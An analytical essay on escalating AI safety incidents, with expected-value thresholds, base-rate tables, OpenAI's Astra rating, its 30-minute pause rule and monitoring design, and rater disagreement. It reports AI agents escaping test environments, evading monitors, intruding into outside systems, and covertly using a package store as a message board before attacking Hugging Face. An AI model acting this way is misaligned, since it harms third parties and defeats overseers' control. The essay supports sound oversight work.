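A simple rule compares what an escalation could save with what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, meaning that it will cause serious harm unless someone intervenes. Let *L* be the avoidable loss, which is the part of the harm that escalating would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of a false escalation, such as a halted training run and a night's work for the team. The responder should escalate when:

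*p* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the lowest probability that justifies escalation, *C* / *L*. If a false escalation costs $2 million and the avoidable loss is $1 billion, the threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500. A responder who sees a 1% chance of a real case should therefore escalate. On average, 99 out of 100 such escalations would be unnecessary, but the hundred would cost about $200 million and save $1 billion.

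The avoidable loss can be much smaller than the total loss. Escalating prevents little if the harm will arrive before anyone can contain it, however large the disaster. It also prevents less if engineers could repair most of the damage the next day. If escalating would prevent only $100 million of a $1 billion loss, the threshold rises to 2%.

A responder can also check further before deciding. If the harm is 30 hours away and takes three hours to contain, an hour of checking adds almost no risk. The loss used in the rule is then only what the hour's delay would cause. If the harm is three hours away, the same delay could allow the full harm to occur, because only two hours would be left to contain it.

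The threshold falls as the avoidable loss grows. The table keeps the cost of a false escalation at $2 million.

| Avoidable loss | Escalate if the chance of a real case is above |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0002%, or one in 500,000 |
| No limit | 0 |

If a company treats human extinction as an unlimited loss, any event with some chance of leading to it qualifies for the highest tier. Nobody can rule out that chance entirely for an odd log entry, so every alert would qualify. The company needs to cap the loss or set a minimum probability, such as the one proposed earlier for threats to survival.

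Without a limit, the rule can even fail to give an answer. Like the calendar bug, the cases that responders set aside have a remote chance of ending in extinction, so the harm from a false escalation would be unlimited too.

### Why most escalations will be false

Suppose a company's monitors flag 10,000 events, of which ten are real incidents. Staff run a check that catches 95% of real incidents and wrongly escalates 2% of harmless events.

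| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The check produces about 209 escalations, of which only 4.5% are real. It is a good check, but harmless events outnumber real ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false escalations than real ones.

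These escalations are still worth making if the threshold is a 0.2% chance that the event is real. Before the check, each event had a 0.1% chance of being real, so escalating all 10,000 would not have been worthwhile. After the check, an escalated event has a 4.5% chance of being real, and a cleared event has a chance of about one in 20,000.

Finding people to handle the escalations is difficult. If each one takes the whole team three hours, 209 will take 26 days of work around the clock, and some of the real cases will be near the end of the queue. Responders who have just handled 20 false alarms may also start to assume that the next alarm is false.

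A second check would shorten the queue. If it kept 95% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 29 escalations, 31% of them real. It would save about $361 million in false escalations but lose $475 million by dropping about half a real case on average. With these figures, the second check is worth adding only if a false escalation costs more than about $2.6 million. A crowded queue could easily push the cost above that, because each false alarm then delays a real case.

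### The caseload of September 2026

AI companies already have to classify incidents before they know all the facts. According to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from test environments, attempts to avoid monitors and website hijackings. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

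At the example's proportions, 30,000 cases would include 30 real emergencies and produce about 628 escalations. Nobody has published the actual proportions. The count Mills reports includes both successful and failed attempts, and some of the attempts came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave.

The total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Mills reports that Anthropic and others do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 incidents. However, those experiments were unusually likely to provoke escape attempts, because the model could not complete the task without escaping.

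Serious cases may be much rarer than one in a thousand. Anthropic found three intrusions into real companies in 141,006 runs, and the check in the example would escalate about 2,823 of those runs. About one in 990 escalations would involve a real intrusion, below the threshold of one in 500. To reach the threshold, the check would have to wrongly escalate no more than about 1% of harmless runs. The comparison is rough, because monitors had not already flagged these runs as suspicious, and nobody has suggested that the three intrusions could have cost $1 billion.

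Even people who go looking for misbehaviour produce many reports that don't hold up. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 entries. They wanted clear and reproducible examples, so some of the other 286 may have been real but poorly documented. A company reviewing old logs will have the same problem, because a record can contain too little detail for the company to tell whether an event was serious or harmless.

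A backlog needs different treatment from live alerts because many of the runs in it have presumably ended, so an emergency team would have nothing to stop. Staff can first look for cases where the agent is still running, still has a working password, or has affected someone who needs a warning. They can group the rest by cause and study them during office hours.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A company can act before the facts are known by treating a model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't.

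On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls.

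On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

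The provisional rating gave OpenAI 25 more days of stronger protection than waiting for proof would have. The rating turned out to be right, but this is weak evidence of how often such ratings will be, since it is a single case and the early results were already strong. The decision could also have been right if Astra had fallen short of Critical, just as it can be sensible to buy fire insurance for a house that never burns down.

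It helped that OpenAI's provisional response stopped only the work on Astra that fell below the new standard. When a response costs less, weaker evidence is enough to justify it. If a false escalation costs $200,000 instead of $2 million, the probability of a $1 billion loss needed to justify escalating falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

However, "cannot rule out" is a vague standard because it specifies no probability. What a company can rule out ranges from almost nothing to almost anything, depending on how much it tests and how much proof it requires. The rule would be easier to check if the company stated in advance which results would clear a model and when it expected to have them.

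### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to live alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams.

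The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate, while OpenAI's wording leaves the teams slightly more discretion. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

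A rule like this matters most for alerts that are still ambiguous after half an hour. In the earlier example of 209 escalations, responders might be able to clear 70% of the false ones within 30 minutes but confirm only half of the real ones. Pausing everything they can't clear would stop all nine or ten real cases and about 60 harmless runs. Pausing only what they can confirm would stop no harmless runs but let about five real cases continue. At $2 million for each false pause, stopping the 60 harmless runs would cost $120 million, far less than five losses of $1 billion each.

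Even if everyone follows the rule, an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. Preventing a harm that takes 20 minutes requires an automatic stop, with the review afterwards.

An alert is also hard to clear conclusively when the evidence includes the model's written reasoning. Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. A responder should still check other evidence, such as network logs, before dismissing an alert because the reasoning looks innocent.

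The incident of 20 September showed how a default can fail. When the training run did not stop automatically, staff were confused about whether they should have stopped it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause about two hours before engineers stopped the run. Some of them may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it had not stopped. The instructions should name the person who must stop a run and state that a failed automatic stop is a reason to stop it by hand.

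Caution of this kind has drawbacks for both OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also warns that its checks on Astra may wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer networks. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

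### Whether raters agree

An escalation rule can only be as consistent as the ratings it uses. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The tool first summarises the reports and lists the harms. A separate step then rates the severity of each harm without using the original reports, because commentary in them had led to mistakes.

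Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common for harms whose ratings depend on wording, such as damage to democratic norms, than for harms measured in numbers. In a few cases the gap was much wider, sometimes because the reports were inconsistent or sparse. Mylius calls the investigation preliminary, and comparing the tool with a person doesn't show how often two people would agree.

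An error of one tier does the most damage at the boundary of the top tier. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents belong in the top tier and 100 belong one tier below. If raters wrongly place 10% of each group in the other, the top tier will contain 18 incidents that belong there and 10 that don't. More than a third of the incidents in the top tier would be misplaced, even though the raters classified 90% of the 120 incidents correctly.

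Automated explanations can also be inconsistent. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies news about AI. Its entry *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) explains that the outage was neither an incident nor a hazard, then discusses classifying it as an incident if harm occurred. Another entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), labels the event a hazard, but the explanation for one article about it uses the label "Complementary Information". This mismatch may arise partly because the hazard label covers the event and the explanation covers a single article. Two examples can't show how common such problems are, but they are a good reason to read the explanation before acting on a label.

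A company could ask two people to rate each case and use the higher rating. If each catches 80% of real cases and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones, and they make their mistakes independently, together they will catch 96% of real cases but wrongly escalate almost 10% of harmless ones. The extra catches are worth the extra false escalations when there are few alerts, but not when there are 10,000. Asking raters to record facts, such as whether the agent reached an outside network, instead of assigning levels should reduce disagreement with fewer drawbacks.

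### Who decides

Whoever is on duty has to give the first rating, because nobody else can act in time. Senior people usually make the later decisions. At OpenAI, the advisers, executives and board members who rule on a model's safeguards all work for or govern the company that bears the losses from a delay.

The escalation rule helps explain why that is a problem. In the first example, the avoidable loss was $1 billion and the threshold was 0.2%. Suppose the company would bear only 5% of that loss, and its customers and the public the rest. If the company counts only its own losses, it will put *L* at $50 million and escalate only when the chance of a real case exceeds 4%. Even if everyone in the company is honest, it would then ignore an event with a 1% chance of being real, although the expected benefit to society of escalating it would be five times the cost.

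Companies also choose how to describe their own incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it did not consider any of the actions breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Anthropic said its models' three intrusions were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because staff had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, as Tom's Hardware reports. Both descriptions may be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check them, and each makes the event sound less serious.

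Outside testers can find incidents that a company missed or did not publish. In August 2026, two testing organisations reported further cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to break into other people's systems and sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. The United States has had less public capacity for such reviews since January 2025, when the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

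Outside reviewers usually arrive too late to choose the first rating, but they can check whether a company's ratings are reasonable. A random sample is a fair way to do this, though it misses rare errors. If reviewers examine 500 of the 9,791 events that the check cleared and find no real cases, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 59 missed cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers will learn more by focusing on the events that came closest to escalation.

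Employees can also catch incidents that are rated too low. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate concerns promptly and commits the company to protecting people who raise them in good faith from retaliation. A company could go further by letting any engineer provisionally raise an incident's rating, while requiring someone outside the affected project to approve a lower one. Some engineers would raise ratings unnecessarily, but a short review could correct those mistakes, while a rating that a project manager quietly lowered to meet a launch date might never be reviewed.

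### Lowering a rating

The escalation rule also determines when an incident should leave the highest tier. An incident should stay as long as another day of the full response would prevent more harm, on average, than that day costs. Suppose the full response costs $100,000 a day, and responders have stopped an agent but think there is a 0.5% chance that another copy is still active. If that copy could do $10 million of preventable damage, another day would prevent $50,000 of damage on average, so they should lower the rating. If it could do $1 billion of preventable damage, another day would prevent $5 million on average, so the response should continue.

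The events before the Hugging Face intrusion show the danger of lowering a rating too soon. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026 after its agents overloaded an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team closed a route that agents had used to gain extra access, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the store. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. The team that had noticed agents reaching the internet in May had also seen them using the store as a message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. The agents had rebuilt the message board by 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face within days.

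The team had repaired the damage without explaining why the agents were behaving that way. Before lowering a rating, responders should be able to say what the agent was trying to do, show that it no longer has access, and confirm that no other agent is doing the same thing. They should also ask other teams about earlier sightings. Asking would have helped in July only if someone had recorded the May observations where the security team could find them.

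Some incidents will never be fully explained, so a provisional rating needs a date by which a named person must confirm or lower it. If that date passes without a decision, the rating should stay in place. Otherwise a company could get rid of an inconvenient rating by waiting.
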